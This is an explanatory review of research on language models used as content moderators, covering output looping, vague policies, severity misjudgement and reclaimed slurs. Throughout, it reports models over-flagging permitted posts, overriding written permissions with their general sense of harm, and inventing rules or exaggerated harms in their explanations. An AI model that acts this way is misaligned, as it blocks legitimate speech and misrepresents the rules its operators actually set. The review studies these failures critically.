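Suppose a model has just written "The number is private." It can repeat that sentence, with probability 0.6, or move on, with probability 0.4. To keep the calculation short, treat each sentence as a single choice. The chance of ten repeats in a row is then 0.6% at temperature 1, 29% at temperature 0.2 and 100% at temperature 0. The true chance may be higher, because a model's confidence in a repetition grows with each copy, as Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*

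Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to reasoning models and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature, and within each family the smaller ones looped more. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

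One proposed explanation is that a model loops when the next useful step is hard to learn and repeating itself is easy. Suppose that in the training data, the useful step comes next 70% of the time and a repeat of an earlier point comes next 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly among them. Each gets 14%, so repetition, at 30%, becomes the most likely choice. A similar imbalance could arise in moderation, where a rule's wording stays the same but the argument connecting it to a post changes every time.

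The effect of low temperature on looping is well established for reasoning models, but less so for the ordinary instruction-tuned models that a service might ask for a one-sentence reason. Several of the instruction-tuned models that Pipis and colleagues tested hardly looped, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Raising the temperature removed most loops in the reasoning models, but the smaller reasoning models still wrote longer answers than the larger ones, so a higher temperature reduces looping without fixing the underlying problem.

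Low temperature also often made models repeat the prompt more. On one of Okulska and colleagues' two prompt sets, SmolLM2 1.7B repeated the prompt 2.27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12.50% at temperature 0.

### Confusing the template with the answer

A chat prompt and its answer form one continuous text, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Training teaches a model to respond after the marker for its turn. A model that has learned this poorly may continue the template instead, for example by writing another instruction.

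This is the least tested of the three causes. Okulska and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which models repeated the instructions instead of giving a short response. In their own tests at temperature 0, all six uncompressed models repeated the prompt more often when it read like an assistant's reply than when it was some other kind of text, as one would expect if the models failed to distinguish the user's turn from their own. But the researchers had also made the two sets of prompts differently.

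*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) distinguishes a small model's ability to do a familiar task from its tendency to follow an instruction that changes the task. In moderation, a model could likewise label Marta's post correctly but fail to explain the label as asked. However, the study concerns instructions that conflict with a task's usual goal, so it does not show that models mistake a template for an answer.

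### Six small models on Mastodon

In one of the largest tests of small models on real community rules, the models produced both repetition and suspicious labels. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) studied Mastodon, a social network of independent servers that each set their own rules. The study collected 50,800 English posts, taking the 50 with the most engagement and the 50 with the least from each server. The servers averaged about seven rules each.

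Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judged every post: Mistral NeMo, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2, Mistral 7B and NeuralChat. The prompt contained the server's rules, the post, and instructions to give a compliance score, a one-sentence justification and a one-sentence suggestion for improvement, in that order, and to avoid extra information. Constrained decoding restricted the score to the permitted numbers, and the researchers set the temperature for the free text as low as each model allowed. The scale was confusing because the prompt labelled 1 as the lowest score but also included 0, which only NeuralChat used.

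The models agreed only modestly on the scores. Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.253, which is usually described as fair. Mistral NeMo, Gemma 2 and NeuralChat agreed somewhat better with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.4. La Cava and Tagarelli take these figures as a sign that the models understood the rules similarly. However, models can agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers had no correct labels to compare with because Mastodon gives no access to past moderation decisions.

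Llama 3.1 8B agreed least with the others because it gave almost every post the top score. After an informative first answer, it also sometimes added pieces of Python code or repeated phrases, which the researchers found only in this model. They report that this noise left its scores "unaffected", and that the scores remained coherent and in line with the rules.

The order of the output supports part of that claim, since the noise came after the score. But the same problem, such as a prompt format that did not suit Llama, could have affected both. Constrained decoding would have hidden the problem in the score because the software accepted only valid numbers, so a valid score is not evidence that the model based it on the post.

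The near-constant top score is a reason for doubt. Suppose another model gives the top score to 80% of posts. A program that gives it to every post will agree with that model 80% of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. La Cava and Tagarelli argue that high scores are expected because moderators had probably removed many of the worst older posts. That may explain why all six models scored most posts highly, but not why Llama found so few problems in posts that the other five also scored.

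Llama's justifications also differed more from the other models' justifications than those did from each other. Llama's pairings scored between 0.56 and 0.59 on a measure of similarity in meaning, while every other pair scored at least 0.65. This could be due to noise or to the different scores Llama was justifying. The researchers do not report how many outputs were noisy or whether the scores differed in those cases, so their claim that the scores stayed in line with the rules is unproven. The pattern suggests that Llama judged these posts poorly with or without the noise.

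The study's human evaluation cannot settle the matter. Thirty experts each looked at 30 posts, chose the best of six outputs for each post and rated only that one, which removed most of the bad outputs before anyone rated them. The ratings were high, although some experts found the scores too harsh. The researchers also noticed that models struggled when a server's only rule was something like "be good".

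### Model size and the order of the output

If small models have trouble writing a clean explanation, putting it before the label could make the label harder to extract. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation-first and label-first prompts that were otherwise identical, using questions about images. Explanation-first prompts led to more formatting errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often wrapped its output in code markers or replied that none of the options applied. Label-first answers were usually cleaner, though some were long or contained repetitive fragments, especially those from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Further training on examples with explanations removed most of these errors.

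Liang and colleagues conclude that reliable explanation-first output requires larger models. Their experiments cannot establish this because both models had about 7 billion parameters. The results do show that two models of the same size can respond in opposite ways to whether the explanation or the label comes first. When the task was to recognise that an image contradicted a sentence, Qwen's F1 was 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the label first, while LLaVA's was 62.4 with the explanation first and 75.6 with the label first.

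*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares models of several sizes on realistic images that each contain one detail that defies common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom. The table gives the models' accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with a prompt for the answer alone and with two step-by-step prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Step by step, first prompt | Step by step, second prompt |
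|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 38 billion | 42.60 | 40.28 | 36.74 |
| InternVL3 | 14 billion | 36.03 | 35.13 | 28.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 36.03 | 29.95 | 29.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 36.08 | 32.98 | 33.32 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 6 billion | 37.55 | 29.13 | 25.08 |

Every model did worse when it reasoned first, and larger models did not consistently lose less. The smallest model lost the most, but the larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one. The loss also varied with the wording of the request. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 model lost 7.6 points with the second prompt but only 0.9 with the first.

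Yin and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct option during reasoning. In over 70% of the cases they grouped, the model gave a wrong option a higher probability than the correct one from the start, and that probability rose as it reasoned. In most of the rest, it started with the correct option and switched after inventing a detail. DeepSeek-v3.1 did better with reasoning under Dong and colleagues' changing rules, so reasoning does not always hurt when a policy departs from common norms. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can restate a written rule exactly while reasoning, but has to put an image into words and may get it wrong.

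### Small models built or tested for moderation

In moderation, model size most clearly affects how much the wording of the prompt matters. *The Gray Area* (2026) gave models a Reddit community's description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. Across 11 versions of the prompt, the standard deviation of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) was 0.073 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.032 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Prompts that asked for JSON produced the most usable labels and, in three of the four open models, the highest macro-F1. So a strict format may not hurt small models that label comments, even though it hurt performance on hard mathematics.

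Training a small model for the task can make up for its size, at least in label accuracy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to apply whatever policy it receives, using contradictory examples to discourage it from memorising particular policies. Across seven areas of harm, it matched or beat the leading models of the time, which were about a hundred times larger. The comparison measured only label accuracy, so it remains unclear whether a model this size can also explain its labels without reciting the policy.

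## What vague rules do to labels and explanations

When a policy leaves a question open, even a model that otherwise writes clean explanations has to answer it from its training, and its explanation may then present that answer as the service's rule.

### Three kinds of gap

Suppose a member of the gardening forum writes, "Only a fool buys roses from Hallam's Nursery. Ring the owner on 555 0199 and tell him so." The forum gives the model its three rules and the instruction "Label the post and explain why."

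| Gap | What the forum left out | What the explanation might claim |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined term | Rule 1 forbids insulting another member but does not define an insult. | The policy forbids disrespectful remarks about any group of people. |
| A missing exception | Rule 3 forbids posting another person's phone number. The moderators have always allowed business numbers but never wrote this down. | The policy permits contact details that a business has made public. |
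| No stated form for the reason | The instruction does not ask the model to name or quote a rule. | The post goes against our guidelines on keeping the forum friendly. |

None of these claims is in the forum's policy, though all three would be sensible rules for an online community. A reader who does not know the policy has no reason to doubt them.

The undefined term leaves the label open, because "only a fool" might or might not insult the members who shop at Hallam's. Because the exception is missing, rule 3 clearly leads to a label the moderators don't want. A model that reads the rule literally will flag the post and accurately explain why, while one that invents the exception will reach the moderators' label for a reason that is not in the policy. The open-ended instruction lets the model give a reason that nobody can trace to a rule, though it may not affect the label.

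A service can close this last gap without changing its policy. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* asks the model for the part of the post that triggered the decision and then for the rule it breaks, in the policy's own wording.

### Communities whose only rule is "be good"

Some Mastodon servers have very vague rules. La Cava and Tagarelli report that when a server's only rule was something like "be good", models might invent standards or recommend generally approved conduct that the community had not adopted. Some servers had avoided writing rules in order to encourage free speech, so advice to be more polite could go against the community's purpose.

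The two researchers noticed this while reading outputs by hand, mainly for posts that the models had scored as non-compliant. They did not count the cases, so it is unclear how common the problem was. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the models to suggest an improvement to each post "if applicable". A model with no specific rule could offer little except general advice.

An undefined term can distort an explanation, as it did in one output that the researchers print as a success. The server banned several named forms of prejudice, "or any hate speech", without defining hate speech. A member complained about older people who call the young lazy, and swore at them. The model called this hate speech. The rule did not name age, so the model must have used its own definition. The model also cited the server's rule against being obnoxious, which fits the post much better,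 so the label was probably right even though the hate speech part of the explanation is doubtful.

La Cava and Tagarelli also found no correlation between the length of a server's rules and the scores its posts received (r = 0.054), and they conclude that the models cope well with very concise rules. This does not follow, because short rules are not necessarily vague. "No nudity" is shorter than a paragraph about mutual respect, but much clearer. Average scores could also stay the same if the models misjudged more posts, scoring some too high and others too low.

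### Four levels of policy detail

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* has better evidence, because the researchers gave the same models the same Bluesky posts with four versions of the policy. The models returned only a label and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

| Version | Words of policy | Share of random posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short label definitions | 242 | Highest, and well above the human rate of 2.7% |
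| Definitions and principles | 1,816 | Lower for most models, but not for gemma3 or mistral |
| Definitions and detailed rules | 1,440 | Lower for every model |
| All three | 3,014 | Slightly higher for some models than with detailed rules alone |

Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, but they affected few posts. Across all four versions, gemma4 made the same flagging decision for 95% of the random posts and qwen3.5 for 96%, mostly because both left the great majority unflagged every time.

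Short definitions probably lead to over-flagging because they describe a kind of harm but not its limits. Bluesky's short definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". The detailed version allows crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement and isn't aimed at a person or group. If a member writes "these bloody slugs have eaten everything", the short definition could justify a flag, but the detailed one rules it out.

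Results from another part of the study, where the models had the short definitions and some example posts but no detailed rules, fit this account. "Rude" accounted for 2,470 of their 5,707 false alarms on random posts, or 43%, though it was only one of nine specific labels.

After a trial with 100 posts, the annotators who set the correct labels supplemented the short definitions with their own decision rules for hard cases such as figurative violent language and political criticism. The detailed rules in the prompt deal with both, so part of the gain in F1 may come from telling the models about exceptions that the annotators were already applying. A service whose moderators follow unwritten exceptions could expect a similar benefit from writing them down.

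Exceptions may not explain the whole effect, because many of the detailed rules widen definitions. For example, the rules for sexual images extend the "sexual" label to men's boxer shorts and women's sports bras. Flagging still fell, and the researchers did not test the exceptions separately.

Principles were less reliable. Bluesky's community guidelines contain a few exceptions, such as those for combat sports and fiction, but they are mostly broad prohibitions under headings such as "Respect Others". These can lead a model that already flags too much to flag even more. Adding the principles made some models flag slightly more posts from verified organisations, although the annotators found no violations in those posts. Detailed rules brought the rate down again.

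The detailed rules probably also made the models miss some violations. Suppose a model with short definitions flags 80 of the 1,000 random posts and catches 20 of the 27 that break a rule. Its F1 is 2 × 20 ÷ (80 + 27), or 0.37. If detailed rules halved its flags and it still caught all 20, F1 would rise to 2 × 20 ÷ (40 + 27), or 0.60, a gain of about 60%. The largest gain in the study was 25%, which with 40 flags would mean the model caught only about 16 violations. Gemma4 also caught fewer violations among the random posts with the full policy (67%) than with short definitions and typical example posts (92%), though the examples may account for part of that difference. Its precision was higher with the full policy (0.42 against 0.31).

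### Whether the label follows the rule

Writing a rule down helps only if the model applies it instead of its general sense of what is harmful. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 under changing rules. Its precision was 0.72 for shop reviews, where general insults are forbidden, and 0.51 for tournament chat, where they are allowed. They suspect that the model's safety training overrides the rule when a text sounds offensive.

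Precision would have fallen even without such an effect, because fewer texts break the tournament rules. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted texts has a precision of 0.77 when 45% of the texts are violations, but only 0.41 when 15% are. The drop alone therefore cannot show that GPT-4.1 ignored the permission.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, test more directly whether a model changes its label when the rule changes. They had four models judge each text under three criteria, one at a time:

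- Appearance: harmful wording is prominent in the text.
- Intention: the author supports or encourages harmful behaviour.
- Demonstration: the text gives practical instructions or details that someone could copy.

To get correct labels for thousands of texts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features without showing it the criteria. They call these scores DECO. A fixed formula for each criterion then turned the scores into labels. Under the appearance criterion, a text is unsafe if its harmful wording scores above 2. Under the intention criterion, it is unsafe if the harmful theme and the writer's support both score above 3, and support exceeds the writer's critical or neutral distance by more than 2. Under the demonstration criterion, it is unsafe if the harmful theme scores above 3 and either step-by-step guidance or vivid detail scores above 4.

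Texts that should get different labels under two criteria are the most revealing. For example, "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions. The table shows how often each model got both labels right for texts whose correct labels differ on these two criteria.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
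|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A model that gave every text the same label under both criteria would score 0, and one that tossed a coin for each label would score about 0.25. Only one of the 16 results is above 0.5.

On Civil Comments, a set of public comments, the models tended to miss harmful intent, and Gemini caught only 25% of the texts that had it. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots, all the models except Gemini tended to flag too much. Llama, for instance, labelled the question about killing someone as unsafe for demonstration too.

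Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the appearance criterion more lenient than the usual definitions of toxicity, so it allows swear words used for emphasis. On both Civil Comments and ToxicChat, all four models made more false alarms than misses under this criterion, as expected if they applied the usual definitions instead.

The criterion's wording may also contribute to the problem. It classifies harmful expressions as unsafe if they are "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant" and safe if they are "only briefly mentioned, mild, incidental". An explicit word used once fits both descriptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clearer prompts might help, but say they kept the criteria in ordinary language because real policies are often just as incomplete.

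As a check against human judgement, five people labelled 200 texts, and their majority label matched the formulas' label for 82% of the texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. These people worked from longer guidelines with many examples, while the models had a few sentences for each criterion. The researchers did not test whether the models would do better with the longer guidelines, so the check doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

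### Advice on definitions and exclusions

Practitioners had already given advice on closing such gaps. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) based their advice in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* on their own experiments and their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta. They later worked on CoPE, the small model that applies whatever policy it receives.

They advise writers to define each important term once and use it consistently. They warn that if a hate speech policy does not list the groups it protects, a model may overlook some, such as women, or add others the writer never intended, such as hobbyists. They also recommend splitting broad categories into smaller ones and listing what a category excludes before what it includes. For the gardening forum, this would mean defining "insult" and putting the exception for business numbers before the ban.

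This advice fits the later results from Bluesky, but it comes from practical experience at the time of GPT-4, and Willner and Chakrabarti give no figures for it. They concede that such policies are burdensome to write and so repetitive that people may find them hard to read. Even their own sample policy mistakenly lists a sentence about threats that do not count as hate crime under the heading for what the category includes.

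A category's name can override even a careful definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested four models that choose from a list of options, each with a definition. Three of them sometimes followed an option's name over its definition. Removing the names from the input eliminated the effect, and adding names to the fourth model's input created it, with no change to the models. If general-purpose models behave the same way, a forum that gives "insult" an unusual definition might do better to call the category "rule 1". The experiment did not include general-purpose models, so the forum would have to test this.

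Worked examples can also help a little. When Dong and colleagues added two to the prompt, the average F1 of six models rose by 0.030 under the changing rules and did not change noticeably on the fixed categories.

### When a longer policy causes errors

Palla and colleagues tested how a policy's wording and the information in it affect accuracy, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,115 requests for playlists from a music service. When they reworded the policy but kept its content much the same, the wordiest version gave the lowest accuracy, and a version with sections and bullet points gave the highest. When they added facts and examples, average accuracy rose, though unevenly across categories.

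Rewording the policy can also change which posts a service removes, even when average accuracy barely changes. The model was almost equally accurate with a concise version of the policy (0.7897) and one with altered punctuation (0.7890), but it labeled some requests differently.

It is not known how long a policy can get before more detail stops helping. Bluesky's full policy is about 3,000 words, while *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* puts X's at 9,412, TikTok's at 10,643 and Meta's at 26,298. Willner and Chakrabarti warned in 2024 that models tend to "lose the plot" in longer instructions. The Bluesky results suggest that newer models can use a 3,000-word policy, but not that they could use Meta's 26,000 words. Labelling the benchmark's 4,000 posts with gpt5.6 also cost more with the full policy ($62.65) than with short definitions ($17).

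New exceptions bring new vague terms. Bluesky's detailed rules allow harsh criticism made "without an intent to attack", which leaves the model to decide what counts as an attack. When gemma4 labelled a post "rude" and qwen3.5 labelled it safe, gemma4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and qwen3.5 the exceptions to it, although both had the same full policy. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on which model had the better label in only 40% of them. A model can also apply a new exception to the wrong rule, as qwen3.5 did when it used a note about rudeness to excuse a possible threat.

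### Whether explanations improve too

Researchers have not yet tested whether clearer rules improve the explanation as well as the label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* collected explanations only with the full policy. Zhang et al. and Palla et al. collected only labels. La Cava and Tagarelli had justifications from hundreds of servers but did not compare them between servers with clear rules and servers with vague ones.

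Adding definitions and exceptions to the rules may help somewhat, because a definition gives the model something accurate to quote, and a written exception gives it a reason to allow a post that would otherwise seem to break a rule.

In an experiment, a clearer policy can make explanations look better even if the model ignores the new text. Suppose the forum adds to rule 3, "You may post a number that a business publishes for its customers." The claim that the policy permits such numbers would be invented before the change and accurate after it, even if the model took it from its training both times. The count of invented exceptions would then fall without any change in how the model read the policy.

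An unusual exception would make a better test. The forum could allow members to post the phone number of anyone who collects swarms of bees, but no other numbers. A model is unlikely to have learned that rule from other communities. If it cites the exception for a swarm collector's number and still flags Marta's, it is probably using the forum's policy.

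## Naming the right rule but misjudging its severity

Even when a policy is clear and the model picks the right rule, it can misjudge how serious the breach is. Suppose the gardening forum adds three levels of severity to its policy:

| Level | What the forum does |
|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | Leaves the post up and sends the member a reminder |
| 2 (serious) | Removes the post |
| 3 (grave) | Removes the post and bans the member |

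One member writes, "Derek, you daft brush, you've planted them upside down." Another writes, "Derek is a worthless idiot, and I'll keep saying so until he leaves." Both posts break rule 1, which forbids insulting another member. The moderators would probably put the first at level 1 and the second at level 3. A model that answers "rule 1, grave" for both names the right rule each time but overrates the severity of the first post, which would lead the forum to ban a member for teasing a friend.

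### Why these are two tasks

A model can often match a post to a rule by its topic and wording. "Daft" and "idiot" both suggest an insult, whoever wrote them. Severity depends more on facts missing from the post, such as whether Derek and the writer are friends, or whether Derek has already asked the writer to stop. An exception may also apply. The forum's policy doesn't define where one severity level ends and the next begins, so the model draws the line based on its training, as it does with an undefined term.

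A policy with only two labels also needs a severity threshold to separate the mildest violations from allowed posts. A model that overestimates the severity of a harmless remark will flag it under such a policy, which leads to over-flagging.

How harsh a model appears also depends on where the line is drawn. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) had three people judge whether each of 1,600 tweets was hate speech, and compared their answers with those of a detection system that used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The system's flags had a precision of 0.47 when the researchers counted borderline English tweets as not hateful, and the same flags had a precision of 0.98 when they counted those tweets as hateful.

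Suppose the forum tests a model on 100 posts that break a rule.

| Outcome | Posts |
|---|---|
| Wrong rule | 10 |
| Right rule, right severity | 54 |
| Right rule, severity one level too high | 30 |
| Right rule, severity one level too low | 6 |

The model names the right rule for 90% of the posts but gets both the rule and the severity right for only 54%. Among the 90 posts with the right rule, its severity ratings are too harsh by an average of (30 − 6) ÷ 90, or 0.27 levels. A test that checked only the rule would give the model a score of 90% and not detect these severity errors.

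The average error can also be misleading. If the model had rated 30 posts too high and another 30 too low, the average error would be zero even though the model had made more mistakes. The forum also couldn't fix the harshness by lowering every rating one level, because that would correct 30 ratings but make 54 correct ones wrong. The share of correct severities among the 90 posts would fall from 60% to 33%.

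### Recognising content and combining rules

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the judgements that severity depends on, though they did not ask models for a severity level. They took published policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, and split them into 93 single rules. They tested ten models that can read both images and text, mostly on 2,166 image-text pairs. In every task, the prompt asked for the decision before a short rationale.

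| Task | What the model decides | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | Which of the listed rules a post meets | 69.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.2 |
| Relations | How one rule affects another | 64.8 (Gemini 3.1) | 86.7 |
| Sufficient evidence | Whether a decision is possible or needs missing context | 64.5 (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 88.9 |
| Added context | Whether a post complies, given its audience and purpose | 67.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.5 |
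| Added context, every version right | The same, scored by case | 35.4 (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 84.2 |

The last row gives the percentage of cases, and the others give macro-F1 out of 100. The human figures are averages for two experts on a sample of 450 posts.

For the second task, the models read a policy without any post and classified the relations between its rules into four types:

- **Override:** one rule cancels another, as when a policy bans images of violence but allows them in posts that condemn it.
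- **Gating:** one rule has to hold before another applies, as when a ban covers only images that someone shares to celebrate violence.
- **Threshold shift:** one rule changes how strict another is, for example by allowing an image behind a warning screen.
- **Independent:** neither rule affects the other.

Threshold shift is the relation closest to severity, and no model scored above 53.5 on it. The two experts who first classified the relations also found it difficult. They agreed fairly well overall (kappa 0.76), but most of their disagreements were about whether a relation was a threshold shift or one of two similar relations, gating and override.

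LLaVAGuard-7B, a guard model for images, scored 83.7 on rules about what a post shows or says, the highest of any model, but only 35.9 on rules about a post's purpose and 4.7 on relations. It scored zero on every type of relation except gating. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 62.4, 41.7 and 25.6 respectively.

Lu and colleagues conclude that training a model for moderation can improve its recognition of harm without preserving its ability to identify how rules combine. Their comparison does not show that the training caused this loss, because they did not test LLaVAGuard's base model. Listing relations between rules is also unlike anything a guard model normally does. Badly formatted answers do not explain the loss, because the breakdown by relation type counts only valid answers.

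### Missing context

In the third task, several leading models made a decision even when the post lacked the context for one. Gemini 3.1 recognised only 4% to 13% of the posts that needed more context, depending on the policy area, and GPT-5.4 recognised 14% to 34%. InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller open model, recognised at least 88% of these posts but also asked for more context on most posts that already had enough.

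In the fourth task, the researchers supplied the missing context by stating whether the audience was general or child-oriented, and whether the purpose was medical, educational, public safety or none of these. The same image could therefore be allowed in one version and forbidden in another. The 35.4% in the table is the share of cases in which the best model judged every version correctly. For a case with two versions, tossing a coin for each would get both right 25% of the time.

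Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 63.1% of the allowed versions and 71.4% of the forbidden ones. If each case had one version of each kind and the errors were independent, it would have got both right in about 45% of cases. The actual figure was 34.7%, which suggests that it often gave both versions the same answer, although cases with more than two versions would also lower the figure.

The smaller open models mostly chose the harsher answer. InternVL3.5-8B was right about 99.5% of the forbidden versions and 22.4% of the allowed ones. When the stated purpose was public safety, it was right only 6.8% of the time, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5.4. A model that forbids nearly everything will score well on forbidden posts even if it doesn't understand them. The general sense of harm that distorted labels in Zhang, Peng and Loftin's criterion tests may also contribute to these errors.

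The correct labels may slightly favour Claude because a Claude 4.6 model and GPT-5.5 made the provisional judgements. Experts settled the cases where the two models disagreed, but the researchers audited only 300 of the cases where the models agreed.

### Reclaimed slurs

Communities sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection. A model that relies on wording will treat this use and an attack alike, because the word is the same. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and the paper compared their majority view with the output of four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older scoring tool.

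No system agreed well with the communities. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was lowest for the one that Black communities have reclaimed. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

The models and annotators may disagree partly because they were given different instructions. The annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not include this assumption. A second prompt included it and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With this prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. A real service often doesn't know who the author is, so the basic prompt may be the more realistic test.

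Chance and Chang also report that systems with reasonable accuracy at identifying reclaimed use still tended to treat it as hateful. This would be a clear case of understanding a post and misjudging its harm, but the evidence is incomplete. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate and harassment. The researchers separately asked it whether each use was reclaimed, but they don't say how many of the high-scoring posts it identified as reclaimed. LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates, nearly always as hate. However, it returns only a safety flag and a category of harm, and the researchers counted every flag as a "derogatory" answer, so its output can't show that it recognised a reclaimed use and flagged it anyway.

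ShieldGemma, a guard model that accepts a written policy, scored better after becoming more lenient. When researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to the general drop in probabilities rather than to the model getting better at telling the two uses apart. The drop was twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the model may have distinguished them somewhat, but it also became more likely to miss real attacks.

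Adding definitions to the prompt also changed how models explained their labels. The prompt asked for the label first and the reasoning last. Terms from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent in the explanations. "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why uses of one slur were derogatory. This does not prove that the models misapplied the definition, since a sentence such as "this use is not reclamatory" would also add to the count. But a service should not take the policy's vocabulary in an explanation as a sign that the model weighed the policy's criteria.

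The general-purpose models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and 100 posts per slur allow only rough comparisons.

### Where the scale comes from

If a policy does not say how serious a breach must be, the solved examples in the prompt can set the standard. Mittal and colleagues added one extremely offensive comment to the examples in their toxicity prompt. FLAN-U-PaLM then flagged 1,166 of 5,000 comments, down 19% from 1,441. The researchers think that a model treats the examples as typical of their class, so a mild insult no longer looks like a violation when the example is extreme.

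The 5,000 comments seem to be a different sample from the balanced test set in the same paper. On that test set, the model with the original prompt caught 77.4% of the 2,500 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others, for a total of about 2,350 flags. At the same rates, 1,441 flags would fit a sample in which about 20% of the comments were toxic. Mittal and colleagues do not describe the sample or say how many of the 275 lost flags were correct, so the result shows that the model became more lenient but not whether its labels got better or worse. They also did not try adding a mild example, so it is unclear whether the extremity mattered or whether any extra example would have had an effect.

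An extreme example made this model more lenient, so such examples cannot explain why other models are too harsh. Mild examples of violations might have the opposite effect, but the experiment did not test that.

Models may also weigh kinds of error differently than people do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this outside moderation in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, using Chinese descriptions of photographs. Each description had one deliberate error in the person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. Twenty-five students and four models scored the descriptions from 0 to 100, and the models gave a reason after each score. The table shows how many points above or below an age error each of the other errors scored. A lower number means a more serious error.

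| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −26.4 | −8.5 | −17.9 | −15.6 | −13.3 |
| Clothing colour | −16.3 | +1.7 | −7.3 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Clothing type | +4.5 | +10.9 | −0.6 | +8.3 | +10.8 |

People considered a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age, while three of the four models treated the two as about equally serious. All the models, like people, treated a wrong gender as the worst error, but by a smaller margin. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have learned social norms about gender but lack human perception of colour, though they did not test this explanation.

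GPT-4o also scored the same errors roughly 30 points higher when it compared the description with a correct description than when it compared the description with the photograph. People's scores differed by at most about 6 points. The experiment used only eight photographs, and getting a shirt's colour wrong is very different from insulting someone. Still, it shows that a model's scores can correlate well with people's overall (0.72 to 0.78 for text alone) even when the model consistently misjudges one kind of error. A forum could have the same problem if its model treated phone numbers and insults as equally serious but its moderators did not.

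### Explanations that overstate the harm

An explanation can exaggerate a breach even when the severity level is right. The model could rate the remark about the daft brush as level 1 and still tell its author that he had made "a hostile personal attack". The forum would then take the right action but give an unfair reason.

Some reviewers of the hate speech system that Liartis and colleagues built said its explanations occasionally exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. The system checks tweets against lists of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek, and also has a language model look for attacks on groups. Eighteen people who work on hate speech and online safety rated its explanations. For English, the average rating for content was 4.24 out of 5 with Claude and 3.92 with a smaller model based on Llama. For Greek, the ratings were 3.35 and 3.19. The researchers did not count the comments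 about exaggeration, which resemble the complaints about harsh scores in La Cava and Tagarelli's Mastodon study.

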